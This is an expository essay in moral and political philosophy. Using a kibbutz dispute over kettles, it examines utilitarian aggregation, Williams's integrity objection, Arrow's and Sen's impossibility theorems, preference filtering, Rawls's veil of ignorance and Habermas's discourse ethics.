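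Hare also says that we should treat other people's interests as a prudent person treats her own, present and future. Rawls disputes this. Giving interests equal weight means that a unit of satisfaction counts the same in any life, but it doesn't require us to pool eleven small gains against one large loss. If the assembly instead compared the tea-drinker with one neighbour at a time, she would win every comparison by 10 to 1. However, the same method would let her loss of 10 block a gain of 9 for each of a thousand people, which seems unfair to them. The separateness of persons is therefore a reason to doubt the simple sum, but it does not supply another rule. Brink (2020), in *Consequentialism, the separateness of persons, and aggregation*, similarly holds that separateness raises questions about adding up interests without answering them.

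The objection is difficult partly because it combines several complaints. *The Separateness of Persons Objection* lists compensation, fungibility and a general resistance to adding up different people's gains and losses. The complaint about compensation is that the tea-drinker gets nothing in return for her loss. A utilitarian can admit this and still think the ban justified, or can suggest that the neighbours give her something, such as a quieter room. The complaint about fungibility is that utilitarians treat people like banknotes, which we can swap for others of the same value without loss. A utilitarian can avoid this by caring about each person's good for its own sake, and so regretting the tea-drinker's loss even while voting for the ban.

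In *Two dogmas of deontology*, Norcross (2009) separates the question of whether we can add up people's goods to judge how good an outcome is from the question of whether the total should decide what we do. He thinks it untenable to deny that we can add them up. He says that people who deny that the total should decide what we do rely on distinctions rejected by almost all consequentialists, who, like utilitarians, judge acts by their outcomes. This explains why the second objection doesn't persuade consequentialists, but it gives nobody else a reason to drop those distinctions.

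Robert Nozick relied on one of them when he objected to *using* a person for someone else's benefit. In the kettle case, the neighbours aren't using the tea-drinker if they gain because the kibbutz saves money on electricity, but they are if they gain because she has to come and sit with them, since her company is then the benefit.

Utilitarians can also give more weight to people who are worse off, a version of the theory that Brink (1993) defends in *The separateness of persons, distributive norms, and moral theory*. If the tea-drinker is the worst-off member and her loss counts double, the ban scores 11 − 20, or −9, and fails. With 21 neighbours it would score 1 and she would lose again, so priority protects her only if few enough neighbours benefit.

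*Prioritarianism and the separateness of persons* objects that this version also neglects the distinction between persons, partly because it ignores "prudential justifications". Suppose the tea-drinker is ill, and an operation would probably help her a great deal but might leave her worse off. She may reasonably think the risk worth taking. A helper who gives extra weight to bad outcomes may have to be more cautious on her behalf than she would be herself. That extra weight makes sense as fairness between people, but nobody else has a competing claim here.

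### George and the weapons laboratory

Bernard Williams raised a different objection that no change in the weights would answer. In *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), written with Smart, he describes George, a chemist with a new doctorate, poor health and small children, who can't find work. His wife supports the family, and the strain is harming the children. An older colleague offers to get him a job at a laboratory researching chemical and biological weapons. George refuses because he opposes such weapons. The colleague replies that the job will then go to someone without scruples who will probably push the research along faster.

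A utilitarian would say George should obviously accept, because his family would be better off and the research would go more slowly. Williams traces this verdict to what he calls negative responsibility, the idea that if only outcomes matter, George is as responsible for what he allows another man to do as for what he does himself.

A utilitarian can reply that George would be miserable in the laboratory and that his misery also counts. Williams points out that George would be miserable because he thought he was doing wrong. If taking the job would maximise utility before anyone counted his guilt, then by utilitarian standards he would be doing right, and his guilt would be irrational. Williams then asks whether irrational pains should count, and imagines a society in which a prejudiced majority can't bear the sight of a harmless minority. If the majority's discomfort counts in full, removing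 the minority may maximise utility. A utilitarian can avoid this conclusion by ignoring pains that people feel only because they hold mistaken views, but must then ignore George's guilt too.

This move would exclude George's distress, however strong, instead of weighing it against other considerations, because the distress came from a moral conviction that the theory rejects. Classical utilitarians avoid this by counting every pain, as Williams acknowledges, but then they must also count the majority's discomfort.

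Williams also thinks that counting George's distress leaves out what matters. George regards his opposition to these weapons as a commitment, something his life is partly about, rather than an unpleasant feeling like a headache. Yet he has to set it aside because another chemist's ambitions happen to have changed the totals. Williams calls this "in the most literal sense, an attack on his integrity", meaning that it separates George's actions from the convictions that make them his own.

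He adds that utilitarians need such commitments. People become happy by caring about things other than happiness, so if everyone cared only about total happiness, there would be no happiness to add up. Rawls makes a similar point about perfect altruists. If everyone votes for whatever everyone else wants, nothing gets decided. A utilitarian therefore has good reason to think that private wants matter.

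The people whom the weapons might kill also have commitments, and could ask why George's should come before their lives. Williams doesn't claim that integrity always comes first. In his other case, a soldier in South America will kill twenty prisoners unless Jim, a visiting botanist, shoots one of them himself. Williams thinks the utilitarian is probably right that Jim should shoot, but denies that Jim could find this out just by adding up the consequences. Commitments can also be bad, and a lifelong bigot may identify with his cause as deeply as George does with his. Integrity makes it a serious matter to ask someone to act against his deepest convictions, but we also have to consider what those convictions are and how much acting on them would harm other people.

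### Reasons to go on living

Williams took the argument further in "Persons, Character and Morality" (1976). Some desires, such as wanting dinner this evening, depend on our expecting to be alive anyway. Others, such as wanting to see one's children grow up or to finish a book, give a person a reason to go on living. Williams calls these categorical desires, and he calls the projects that grow out of them ground projects. These projects need not be selfish and may even require great sacrifices. He argues that it is unreasonable to expect a man to give up, for the sake of impartial morality, the project that gives him an interest in being in the world at all.

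Few preferences are this important. The tea-drinker would be sorry to lose her kettle, but she would still have reasons to live. The mother who wanted her children to sleep at home has a stronger claim, since raising her children may well be a ground project.

Even for ground projects, the argument may protect less than it seems to. If a man lives only for revenge, the police should stop him, although he may then have nothing to live for. Williams could answer that he is asking about the man's own reasons, and that someone who cares only about revenge may have no reason to give it up. That may be right, but it limits what moral argument can persuade the man to do, not what others may do to stop him. The mother needs a reason that also applies to the neighbours who want her children back in the children's home.

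In *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality*, Railton (1984) accepts that trying to live morally can alienate people from their commitments, their feelings and one another. He replies that a consequentialist need not always think about consequences. According to *The Alienation Objection*, Railton's "sophisticated consequentialist" is committed to a life that does the most good but doesn't especially care about thinking like a consequentialist.

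In one of Railton's examples, Juan and his wife Linda live in different cities. Linda is low one week, so Juan makes an extra trip to see her. He goes because he loves her, without first working out what a charity could do with the fare. If husbands always made that calculation, their marriages would be worse, and the world probably would be too. But Juan would change his ways if he came to believe that they did more harm than good. Railton admits that the fare might have paid for a well in a drought-stricken village, so the trip may have been wrong even though Juan has the right character.

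The example answers Williams's complaint that a man has "one thought too many" if he checks that morality permits him to rescue his wife before he does so. Cocking and Oakley (1995), in *Indirect consequentialism, friendship, and the problem of alienation*, think the alienation remains, because the consequentialist's friendships still depend on a condition that his friends might reasonably resent. But ordinary friendships also have conditions. Most people would drop a friend who turned out to be a murderer, and this doesn't make their friendships false. Linda might still object to Juan's condition, since he would have to consider leaving her if the marriage stopped being for the best overall, even if she had done nothing wrong.

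Railton is less help to George, who is already deliberating and has just heard his colleague add up the consequences. Railton could tell him that people with strong scruples do more good over a lifetime, so he should keep the character that makes him refuse. But by the same reasoning, George should try to lose his scruples if people without them did more good. Railton makes room for commitments in how people think and feel, but he still judges an act right or wrong by its results.

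### Young on the impartial public

Williams defends a man whose convictions conflict with the impartial standpoint. Iris Marion Young asked who could occupy that standpoint and what happened to the people whom others thought unfit for it. In her 1986 article *Impartiality and the Civic Public*, she urged movements for emancipation to break with modern political ideals rather than try to rescue them. She developed her view in her book *Justice and the Politics of Difference* (1990). The book's chapter on impartiality, published in Portuguese as *O ideal da imparcialidade e o público cívico* (2012), opens with the image of a table that keeps judges at a distance from both parties to a dispute.

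In her account, modern political thinkers expected citizens to reason in public like judges, considering what they all shared and leaving need, feeling and particular attachments at home. SuperSummary's *Justice and The Politics of Difference* quotes her description of the resulting divisions "between universal and particular, public and private, reason and passion". Men associated women with feeling and the care of bodies, so they placed women in the private sphere along with need and feeling. The citizen was supposed to be anybody, but he had the traits of propertied men whose wives and servants looked after the children. Stirner had noticed something similar about the respectable citizen of his day, and Seyla Benhabib later criticised Rawls's imagined choosers on related grounds.

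Young claims that impartiality is impossible, because everyone reasons from some position in life, and that the ideal of impartiality excludes people. One claim could be true without the other.

The kettle sum shows why the impossibility claim matters. A spectator who loves company might imagine an evening without a kettle and feel a loss of 2, where the tea-drinker would feel 10. His total would be 11 − 2, or 9, so the ban would look like an easy decision. He would be sincere and his arithmetic would be correct, but he would have underestimated her loss. This is a reason to ask her how much she would lose, not to give up trying to be impartial, because we can correct large errors even if we can never be perfectly accurate.

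The exclusion claim would hold even if someone were perfectly impartial, because the public rules might still require citizens to set aside their needs in public life. The claim doesn't apply to every impartial ideal, since the sympathetic spectator at least tries to feel each person's needs and attachments and excludes none of them on principle. It applies better to Diderot, who wanted people to reason about justice while their passions were silent, and to a Rousseauian assembly, whose members must vote as citizens rather than private persons.

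Young connects the two claims by arguing that people who believe they are impartial will, even without intending to, mistake their own outlook for everyone's and dismiss other outlooks as biased. On the kibbutz, every member could attend the evening meetings on the same terms, and all parents were free to go while their children slept in the children's homes. Once the children slept at home, parents such as Yehuda Ben Gigi had to stay away, although nobody had voted to exclude them.

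*Polity and Group Difference* (Young, 1989) distinguishes three meanings of universal citizenship. It can mean that everyone takes part, that citizens attend to what they have in common and not to how they differ, or that the same rules apply to everyone whatever their circumstances. The evening meetings had the same rules for everyone, but some people could not take part.

### Impartial rules and partial lives

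Brian Barry's *Justice as Impartiality* (1995) defends impartiality by limiting where it applies. Barry distinguishes first-order impartiality, which means not favouring anyone in everyday conduct, from second-order impartiality, which concerns a society's institutions and public morality (Sládeček, *Second-order Impartiality and Public Sphere*, 2016). He demands the second kind. His test is whether anyone could reasonably reject a principle as a basis for informed and unforced agreement (Times Higher Education, *Liberty, neutrality, equity*, 1997). Pelligra notes in *Mind the Economy/ Justice 128* that this does not require anyone to be an altruist or to deny who they are.

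A mother who buys shoes for her own child and not for the neighbour's is partial. The rule that lets parents favour their own children can still be impartial, because it applies to all parents and because children generally do better when particular adults look after them. Hooker, in *When Is Impartiality Morally Appropriate?*, distinguishes between assessing rules impartially and applying them impartially. A judge has to apply the law the same way to friends and strangers, but she may invite only her friends to dinner.

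Barry's distinction also helps with Williams's problem. A rule that lets people refuse weapons work on grounds of conscience could pass Barry's test. George could then turn down the job without asking for a special exemption or showing that his refusal would produce the best results. He would still have to decide whether refusing was wise, and his family would still need money.

Second-order impartiality also answers part of Young's objection. It does not require anyone to stop loving their children or to act without feeling. It also need not exclude need from public debate, since a person's need can be her reason for rejecting a rule. The tea-drinker can say that a ban would take away her only hour alone, while letting occupants decide what to do in their own rooms would burden her neighbours much less.

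But someone still has to decide whether her objection is reasonable, and Young's point about position applies to whoever decides. Barry's test does not remove this problem, because it relies on the same imagination that misled the sociable spectator.

A narrower version of Young's point about exclusion still holds, because a rule can seem impartial to everyone who discusses it and still suit only people who live as they do. Barry could say that parents may reasonably reject evening meetings, and that the kibbutz should change the time or pay someone to mind the children. Either would be a good solution, but the parents have to raise their objection at the assembly, which meets in the evening when they are at home with their children.

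## Combining preferences by a rule

Barry's test requires the kibbutz to judge whose objections are reasonable. The kibbutz could avoid that judgment by adopting a rule that turns members' rankings of the options into a decision. Each member may rank the options in any order, for any reason. This account is procedural because it specifies how to decide and lets the procedure determine what is decided. Nobody has to establish what human beings need, or whether a wish for solitude is really shyness.

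### Majorities that run in a circle

Majority voting is the obvious rule, and it works well with two options. Suppose there are three: a kettle in every room (A), one shared kettle in each building (B) and no kettles (C). The tea-drinker ranks them A, B, C. A second member likes the shared kettle best and would rather have none than one in every room, so he ranks them B, C, A. A third wants everyone in the dining hall and thinks gatherings around a shared kettle would hurt the hall more than people sitting alone in their rooms would, so she ranks them C, A, B.

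The tea-drinker and the third member prefer A to B. The tea-drinker and the second member prefer B to C. The second and third members prefer C to A. So A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. Each member's ranking is consistent, but whichever option the assembly adopts, two of the three members prefer another. Condorcet described this paradox in 1785, the year he published the jury theorem.

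Whoever sets the order of voting can then choose the result. If the chair puts A against B and then the winner against C, the assembly ends up with no kettles, but if he starts with B against C, it ends up with a kettle in every room. The political theorist Gerry Mackie, in *Democracy Defended* (2003), explains how a voter can respond. If the tea-drinker sees that A will lose to C in the second round, she can vote for B in the first, even though she prefers A. B then beats A and goes on to beat C, so she gets her second choice instead of her last.

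Many groups never face this problem. If the third member had ranked the options C, B, A, the shared kettle would have beaten both of the others. The options run from permissive to strict, and each member would then have had a favourite and liked the other options less the further they were from it on that scale. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that when an odd number of voters have preferences like this, majority voting never produces a cycle and the middle voter's favourite wins. That helps people compromise, but it offers little to someone at the end of the scale, such as the tea-drinker.

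### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow asked in 1951 whether any other rule could do better. He wanted a rule that would turn individual rankings into one collective ranking, perhaps with ties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives his conditions in their modern form, which in plain words are:

- The rule works for any rankings that people might have.
- It always produces a ranking from better to worse, and never a circle.
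- If everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking does too.
- Nobody is a dictator, meaning a person whose strict preferences always prevail, whatever the others want.
- The collective ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two. Arrow called this the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

Arrow proved that with three or more options and at least two people, no rule meets all five conditions. For example, majority voting meets four of them but can produce a circular ranking (A over B, B over C, C over A), and a rule that always copies one member's ranking fails only the condition against dictators.

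The theorem covers rules that must cope with every possible set of rankings. Some sets cause no trouble, so it doesn't show that every vote goes wrong. It also covers only rules that use rankings, which don't record how strongly anyone feels. Arrow left strength out because he thought it "seems to make no sense" to add one person's utility to another's. In the earlier example, the tea-drinker lost 10 units from the ban and each of eleven neighbours gained 1. Rankings would show only eleven people against one, even if she lost 1,000.

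A rule can escape Arrow's theorem by using more information. Sen showed that measuring how strongly each person feels isn't enough unless the rule also compares one person's feelings with another's. Members could instead grade each option from "excellent" to "terrible", and the assembly could rank the options by their middle grades. With an odd number of members, this meets all of Arrow's conditions, restated for grades. But it relies on members meaning much the same thing by "terrible". If they might use the words very differently, the grades carry no more information than rankings do, and a closely related impossibility result applies.

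Another way out is to drop the independence condition, as rules like the Borda count do. According to the encyclopedia, Mackie complains that the condition misuses the word "irrelevant". In the 2000 American presidential election, voters' opinions of Abraham Lincoln would be an odd basis for deciding whether they preferred Gore to Bush, but the condition also excludes their opinions of Ralph Nader, who was on the ballot.

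Arrow's conditions also don't guarantee everyone a vote, which matters for the erasure argument. Suppose the assembly throws away the tea-drinker's ballot and follows the majority of the other eleven. This makes nobody a dictator, and it respects unanimity, since the eleven prefer anything that all twelve prefer. To rule it out, the kibbutz needs a further condition, usually called anonymity, under which swapping two people's ballots never changes the result. The members must therefore decide to give everyone equal weight before they count the ballots.

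### Is there a popular will?

In *Liberalism against Populism* (1982), the political scientist William Riker drew a much larger conclusion from Arrow's work. He rejected "populism", his term for the view that democratic decisions express what the people want. He thought voting could do no more than let citizens remove officials.

Besides circles, Riker relied on the fact that different rules can pick different winners from the same rankings. Mackie gives an example with 100 voters and three candidates, here called X, Y and Z. Forty voters rank them X, Y, Z, thirty-five rank them Z, Y, X, and twenty-five rank them Y, Z, X. If the candidate with the most first places wins, X wins with 40. If the top two go to a second round, Z beats X 60 to 40. If the winner must beat each rival one to one, Y wins, beating X 60 to 40 and Z 65 to 35. *Empirical social choice* (Kurrild-Klitgaard, 2014) quotes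 Riker's conclusion that the result is sometimes "as much an artifact of morally imperfect methods" as of people's real wishes, and that we usually can't tell when.

Mackie (2009), in *The Reception of Social Choice Theory by Democratic Theory*, replies mostly with evidence. Theorists used to estimate how often circles occur by assuming that every ranking is equally likely. Then three voters ranking three options produce a circle in 12 of 216 possible cases, and the chance rises with more voters or options. But Mackie points out that no other assumption makes circles so likely. Real people live in the same world, so their rankings resemble one another, and he says that even a slight resemblance makes circles rarer as the electorate grows. He finds that circles are absent or trivial among large electorates, and that common voting rules usually agree when applied to real preferences. He also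 thinks that nearly all the supposed historical examples are mistakes.

Circles probably happen sometimes. Kurrild-Klitgaard describes an analysis of polls from the 2009 Romanian presidential election, in which Antonescu would have beaten Basescu, Basescu would have beaten Geoana, and Geoana would have beaten Antonescu. Basescu won the actual second round against Geoana with 50.33 per cent. The analysis is good evidence but not proof, because nobody recorded the voters' full rankings and it had to rely on polls that compared candidates in pairs.

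Ingham (2018), in *Why Arrow's Theorem Matters for Political Theory*, argues that populists would have a problem even if majority preferences never ran in a circle. He imagines an election with honest candidates, well-informed voters and fair rules, in which majority preferences do run in a circle, so for every candidate, a majority prefers someone else. If a result is legitimate only when the people like no other option better, nobody could legitimately win. That is hard to believe, because nobody did anything wrong. Ingham adds that the same problem arises if voters give their sincere judgments about the common good, so Rousseau can't avoid it by telling citizens to ignore their own preferences.

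Ingham's argument is sound, and it defends outvoted citizens against Rousseau's claim that a citizen's defeat shows she mistook the general will. If majority preferences form a cycle, every possible winner would lose to some other option in a majority vote, so her defeat doesn't show that she was mistaken. She may still have to obey the result because the vote was fair, but nobody can justifiably claim that she secretly willed it.

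Arrow's and Riker's work doesn't justify rulers in ignoring elections, because if votes can't reveal a popular will, a dictator can't claim to embody one either. Mackie recalls an acquaintance who drew the opposite conclusion, saying that Arrow and Riker had shown democracy to be arbitrary and meaningless and that China therefore needed a paternalistic dictatorship.

### The Prude and the Lewd

A fair vote could still ban the tea-drinker's kettle. A rule based only on who prefers what must give the same result in a vote about her room as in a vote about the colour of the dining hall, if the same people are on each side. Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, held that some choices should belong to the person they concern. You should be free to choose the colour of your walls even if most of the community would like them white, and to choose whether you sleep on your back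 or your belly.

Sen then showed that even a very small amount of this liberty can conflict with unanimous preferences. In his example, there is one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* and two people, whom he calls the Prude and the Lewd. Either the Prude reads it (a), the Lewd reads it (b), or nobody does (c). The Prude would like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than have the Lewd read it, so he ranks the options c, a, b. The Lewd would enjoy reading the book, but would get more enjoyment from the thought of the Prude having to read it, so he ranks them a, b, c.

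| Comparison | What settles it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The Prude reads it, or nobody does | The Prude decides about his own reading | c beats a |
| The Lewd reads it, or nobody does | The Lewd decides about his own reading | b beats c |
| The Prude reads it, or the Lewd does | Both prefer a | a beats b |

So b beats c, c beats a, and a beats b. Each option loses to another, so none is best. Sen proved that this can happen under any rule that accepts all possible rankings, follows unanimous preferences and lets at least two people each decide one such matter. His proof doesn't use Arrow's independence condition, so Mackie's doubts about that condition don't affect it.

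The clash arises because each man cares more about what the other reads than about what he reads himself, which Econlib calls nosiness. If both cared only about their own reading, b would suit them perfectly, since the Lewd would have the book and the Prude would not. But a private sphere offers little protection if it disappears whenever the neighbours are nosy. *The impossibility of a Paretian republican* argues that republican freedom, the security from a master's power that Rousseau wanted, faces a version of the same paradox and can't easily escape it by assuming people have more convenient preferences. That seems right, because someone who is free only while others happen to leave her alone lacks the security republicans want.

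Saari and Petron (2019) instead think the circle shows where people's choices impose difficulties on others. One of their solutions lets a person decide a matter only if this imposes no "strong negative externalities". When the Lewd chooses to read the book, the Prude does get his last choice instead of his first. But being shocked is a very different complaint from being robbed. If shock is enough to cancel a right, the tea-drinker loses her kettle once her neighbours object to it strongly enough.

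### Nozick and Gibbard

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick replied that Sen was wrong to use rights to rank outcomes. For Nozick, people first exercise their rights, which fixes some features of the world, and society then chooses among the remaining possibilities. The Prude leaves the book alone and the Lewd reads it, so b is the result, and society has nothing left to rank. Similarly, the assembly would leave the tea-drinker's room off its agenda rather than weigh her right to a kettle against the dining hall.

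This removes the circle, but both men would still have preferred a. Nozick can accept that, because he never promised that exercising their rights would get people what they most want. His answer helps the tea-drinker less than it first appears, because he lets people join communities with rules as strict as they like, and she chose to join a kibbutz that holds its property in common. He would have to know what she agreed to before he could say whether the choice was still hers.

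The philosopher Allan Gibbard suggested in 1974 that people may waive their rights. If the Prude insists on not reading the book, the Lewd will read it, which is the outcome the Prude likes least. So the Prude gives up his right and reads it himself (outcome a). Gibbard has a more appealing example in which the rankings have the same structure. Edwin would like to stay single, but he would rather marry Angelina than see her marry the judge. Angelina wants Edwin, but would take the judge over staying single, and the judge is willing. If Edwin insists on staying single, Angelina will marry the judge, so it makes sense for Edwin to propose to her.

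People often do give up a right to get something they want more. In Crooked Timber's *Lewd and Prude* (2009), the two readers agree that only the Prude will read the book. But someone would then have to make sure that he read it and that the Lewd stayed away from it, and a liberal should not want to enforce that.

Gibbard's formal rule doesn't require anyone to agree to waive a right. If people's rankings show that they would gain by waiving it, the rule treats it as waived. The tea-drinker makes a bargain if she signs away her kettle in return for a quieter room, but if the assembly only calculates that she would have accepted, it treats a hypothetical choice as an actual one, which is what Berlin objected to. Someone who has the right to waive something should also have the right to refuse a good offer for it.

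### Which preferences to count

Nosy preferences cause the problem in Sen's example, so a designer might exclude them. In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished personal preferences, which are about what a person will enjoy or have herself, from external preferences, which are about what other people should have. He argued that a utilitarian who wants to treat people as equals should count only personal preferences.

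Suppose five of the twelve members want kettles in their own rooms. Three others would miss company in the dining hall. The remaining four would notice no difference but disapprove of people who like to be alone. The ban wins by seven to five if everyone's preference counts but loses by five to three if only personal preferences count, so the four change the result although they have nothing at stake.

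Dworkin called this a kind of double counting, because the three who want a full hall benefit from other people's preferences as well as their own. H. L. A. Hart, another legal philosopher, replied that nobody votes twice. Each of the four has one preference and the assembly counts it once, so ignoring it would treat the four unequally. Hart is right about the counting, but Dworkin's better argument is that the count was supposed to treat each member's way of life as equally worth serving, and the four are using it to say that some ways of life deserve less.

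The two kinds of preference are often hard to separate. A neighbour may miss the tea-drinker's company partly because he disapproves of solitude and can't relax while he knows that someone is alone. Dworkin suggested using rights to take decisions away from the majority where external preferences would probably determine the outcome, rather than having officials inspect people's motives. Rights in his account correct a fault in how preferences are counted, unlike Nozick's, which limit the count from outside.

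Dworkin's rule also excludes generous preferences. For the mother who wanted her children at home, her wish for a closer family life would count because it is personal, but her wish for the children to be happier would not. Neither would the vote of a member who doesn't drink tea but feels sorry for someone who wants to. The children's own preferences could count, but if they are too young to express any, the rule still excludes what the people most likely to speak for them want on their behalf.

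The economist John Harsanyi, a utilitarian, excluded a narrower set of preferences in "Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour" (1977): clearly antisocial ones, such as those that come from sadism, envy, resentment or malice. Suppose 200 people enjoy watching a man's humiliation. If each gains 1 and he loses 100, a simple sum favours the humiliation by 100. Harsanyi thought that utilitarians count other people's preferences out of goodwill towards them, and that goodwill can't require anyone to help one person hurt another. His rule excludes the spectators' malicious preferences, but the spectators remain members of the moral community and their other preferences still count.

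A utilitarian would find this reason hard to reject because it comes from within the theory. But it gives little protection to the tea-drinker, whose neighbours mean well. Harsanyi also replaced the preferences people express with idealised ones, which he called their true preferences. He therefore had to judge whether each wish was antisocial and whether it was a true preference, and the neighbours could dispute that the tea-drinker's wish was a true preference.

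In "Laundering Preferences" (1986), the political theorist Robert Goodin defended filtering in general. A society can filter the results of a count, for example with a bill of rights that blocks some of them, or it can filter the preferences that go in. Goodin argued that filtering the input can be compatible with respect for what people want. People have preferences about their own preferences. For example, an envious man may wish he weren't envious. People also filter themselves when they have to argue in public, because few will admit that they want a neighbour to suffer.

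Self-filtering is gentler than letting an official strike out wishes, and it often works well. But public debate can suppress wishes that are merely embarrassing as well as cruel ones. In an assembly devoted to the common life, "I like to drink my tea alone" may sound almost as shameful as spite. If the tea-drinker keeps quiet for that reason, her wish will go uncounted because it is private, even though no rule excludes it. The assembly could reduce this risk by using a secret ballot or by letting members state wishes without justifying them.

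### How far the erasure argument reaches

A rule that only combines rankings doesn't identify any wants that belong to human beings as such, so it avoids premise (1) of the erasure argument. Arrow assumed that people's rankings are consistent, but a consistent ranking can put anything first, including solitude. Even a unanimous preference is only one that these voters happen to share, and it would stop being unanimous if one of them changed her mind.

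The rule also works without classing other wants as merely private, which premise (2) requires. Sen and Dworkin class some wants as personal, but they do so to protect them. Dworkin reverses the argument, since he would count the tea-drinker's wish for an hour alone and ignore her neighbour's opinion about how she should live, even if the neighbour's opinion is less selfish.

Premise (3), that private wants have no weight in a conflict, is false for any rule that treats all ballots alike. Under majority rule, the tea-drinker's vote decides the matter whenever the others split evenly. But if the same eleven neighbours outvote her every year, she goes without a kettle just as she would if they had excluded her wish, which is a good reason to give her a right as well as a vote.

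Exclusion returns when designers filter preferences, because they need a standard that applies to everyone. Harsanyi's standard is goodwill, and Dworkin's is equal respect for different ways of life. Both concern what a preference demands for other people, so neither supports ignoring a want merely because it is the person's own. The conclusion in (4), that a person's preferences count only where they match the standard, holds for a sadist's wish to see someone suffer but not for the tea-drinker's wish to be alone.

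## Procedures of agreement

The same eleven neighbours can outvote the tea-drinker every year, even under a fair voting rule. Philosophers who start from agreement require more than a fair vote. They hold that a rule is legitimate only if everyone who must live under it could accept it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason* traces the idea to Hobbes, Kant and Rousseau. Its usual basis is that nobody is naturally subject to anyone else's authority, so people who make rules for others owe them a justification.

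If values must be ones that every member could accept, the result depends on what "could" means. If every member must accept a value as she is today, one stubborn person can block anything. If she only has to accept it under better conditions, the philosopher must describe what she would be like under those conditions, and that description may fit a standard human being better than it fits her.

### Behind the veil

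In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls imagines people agreeing on the basic principles of their society without knowing who they are in it. He calls this situation the original position. A "veil of ignorance" hides from each party her class, race, gender, talents, religion, values and psychological peculiarities. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, the parties still know general facts about economics, psychology and biology. Each knows that she has some idea of a good life and wants to pursue it, but she doesn't know what that idea is.

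The encyclopedia explains the veil by comparing it with John Locke's theory, in which the parties know everything about themselves. Propertied men can then demand terms that favor them, so Locke accepts a state in which women and poorer men have no vote. Kibbutz members who know that they love the dining hall could similarly insist on a ban on kettles. Behind the veil they would be more careful, since any of them might be the one who wants to be alone.

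Harsanyi proposed a thinner veil, behind which the chooser knows what everyone wants but not which of them he will be. In the earlier example, the ban means that the tea-drinker loses 10 and each of eleven neighbours gains 1. A chooser with an equal chance of being any of the twelve expects to gain (11 − 10)/12, or about 0.08, so he picks the ban. Rawls's parties can't do this calculation, because his veil hides everyone's desires, including their own. Rawls hides them because he wants to judge institutions fairly, and people's desires are partly shaped by the institutions they grew up with. If desires counted in a segregated society, for example, racial prejudice would help to decide whether segregation was just.

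Because the parties cannot rely on their own desires, Rawls has them choose on the basis of primary goods, which are useful for almost any plan of life: rights and liberties, powers and opportunities, income and wealth, and the social conditions of self-respect. He argues that they would first secure equal basic liberties, including freedom of conscience and association and a right to personal property. They would then require fair equality of opportunity and allow economic inequalities only where these benefit the worst-off most. The tea-drinker's wish therefore has no influence on the choice of principles, but each party has a reason to protect the freedom to pursue wishes like hers.

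This protects her less on a kibbutz than in the wider society. Rawls's principles apply to a society's main institutions, but a kibbutz is an association that people join. The principles guarantee that she may leave, which is a difficult remedy for someone who has spent her life there and owns almost nothing.

Rawls also uses primary goods as a common measure, comparing people by their shares of these goods rather than by how satisfied they are. In a 1982 essay he considered one person content with milk, bread and beans, and another distraught without expensive wines and exotic dishes. In his view, if they have the same income, the second has no claim to more, because adults can take responsibility for their tastes. That seems fair, and it is unlikely to harm someone who only wants an hour alone.

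The measure works less well for people whose bodies differ. Sen objected in 1980 that someone who uses a wheelchair may need a larger income than other people just to get about, even without having cultivated any expensive taste, so equal shares can leave people with very different lives. Rawls assumed for simplicity that everyone's capacities fall within a normal range, and left harder cases for later. This assumption does more than the veil of ignorance to base his theory on a general human being.

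### The generalised and the concrete other

Benhabib's *The Generalized and the Concrete Other* took up the psychologist Carol Gilligan's controversial argument that leading accounts of moral development undervalued people who reason about care and relationships. Benhabib connected this to two ways of regarding another person. We can see her as a "generalised other", with the same rights and duties that we claim for ourselves, and ignore what makes her different. Or we can see her as a "concrete other", with her own history, attachments and needs. Benhabib thought that most modern theories of justice admitted only the generalised other and left the rest of the person in private life, as Young also found.

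She objects that people are distinct from one another partly because of the traits that Rawls's veil hides. Without them, the twelve parties have the same information, motives and thoughts. No party can put herself in another's place, because nothing distinguishes that place from her own. The charge is awkward for Rawls, who had accused utilitarians of neglecting the separateness of persons. Some liberals have since made it too. *Does Convergence Liberalism Risk Anarchy?* (Schultz-Bergin, 2021) reports their complaint that Rawls idealises people until they are "effectively the same person", and adds that Rawls more or less says this himself about the parties.

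Rawls can admit that the parties are identical because he doesn't think they are people. He calls the original position a "device of representation", which we use to work out what our convictions about justice imply. We enter it by leaving some information out of our reasoning, much as a mathematician ignores facts about herself when she checks a proof. Rawls also compares the parties to trustees, each acting for someone whose aims she doesn't know. Once the parties have chosen the principles, actual people use the resulting liberties to pursue their own aims. Rawls also doesn't say that the tea-drinker has really agreed to anything, so he avoids the impersonation that Berlin described.

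This is a good answer to the charge that Rawls has a false picture of the self, but a weaker answer to the worry that the parties know too little. A trustee who doesn't know her client's aims has to rely on general knowledge of what people need, and that knowledge may be poor. If the psychologists of the day regarded every wish for solitude as a symptom of shyness, the parties would share their mistake. Nobody behind the veil could correct it by saying that she liked being alone, because nobody there would know whether she did.

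### Letting people speak for themselves

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas wants people to test proposed norms by discussing them. Kant, as Habermas (1998) reads him, assumed that each of us can imagine ourselves in everyone else's situation. That might work among people with similar lives and interests. Where these differ, Habermas argues, people must communicate so that each can test a proposed norm from "his own understanding of himself and of the world".

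Habermas's test is the principle of universalisation (U). A norm is valid only if everyone affected could freely accept the effects that general compliance would probably have on each person's interests, and prefer them to the effects of the known alternatives. Members who propose a ban on kettles would have to explain how it would affect each member, compare it with a shared kettle or no ban, and reach agreement without threats. If the tea-drinker still has good reason to refuse, the ban fails, even if eleven people want it.

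Ndayambaje (2017), in *What Goes Wrong in Habermas's Pragmatic Justification of (U)?*, explains Habermas's claim that the universalization principle (U) follows from what people already presuppose when they argue. Someone who tries to convince others, rather than merely frighten them, has to suppose that anyone may speak and that only the better argument should win. But people could accept those rules of debate and still believe that a good norm is one that makes people more sociable, regardless of how it affects their interests. Abizadeh (2005), in *In Defence of the Universalization Principle in Discourse Ethics*, reports a related criticism by Joseph Heath, who thinks (U) wrongly grounds moral validity in interests when Habermas's own theory should ground it in dialogue.

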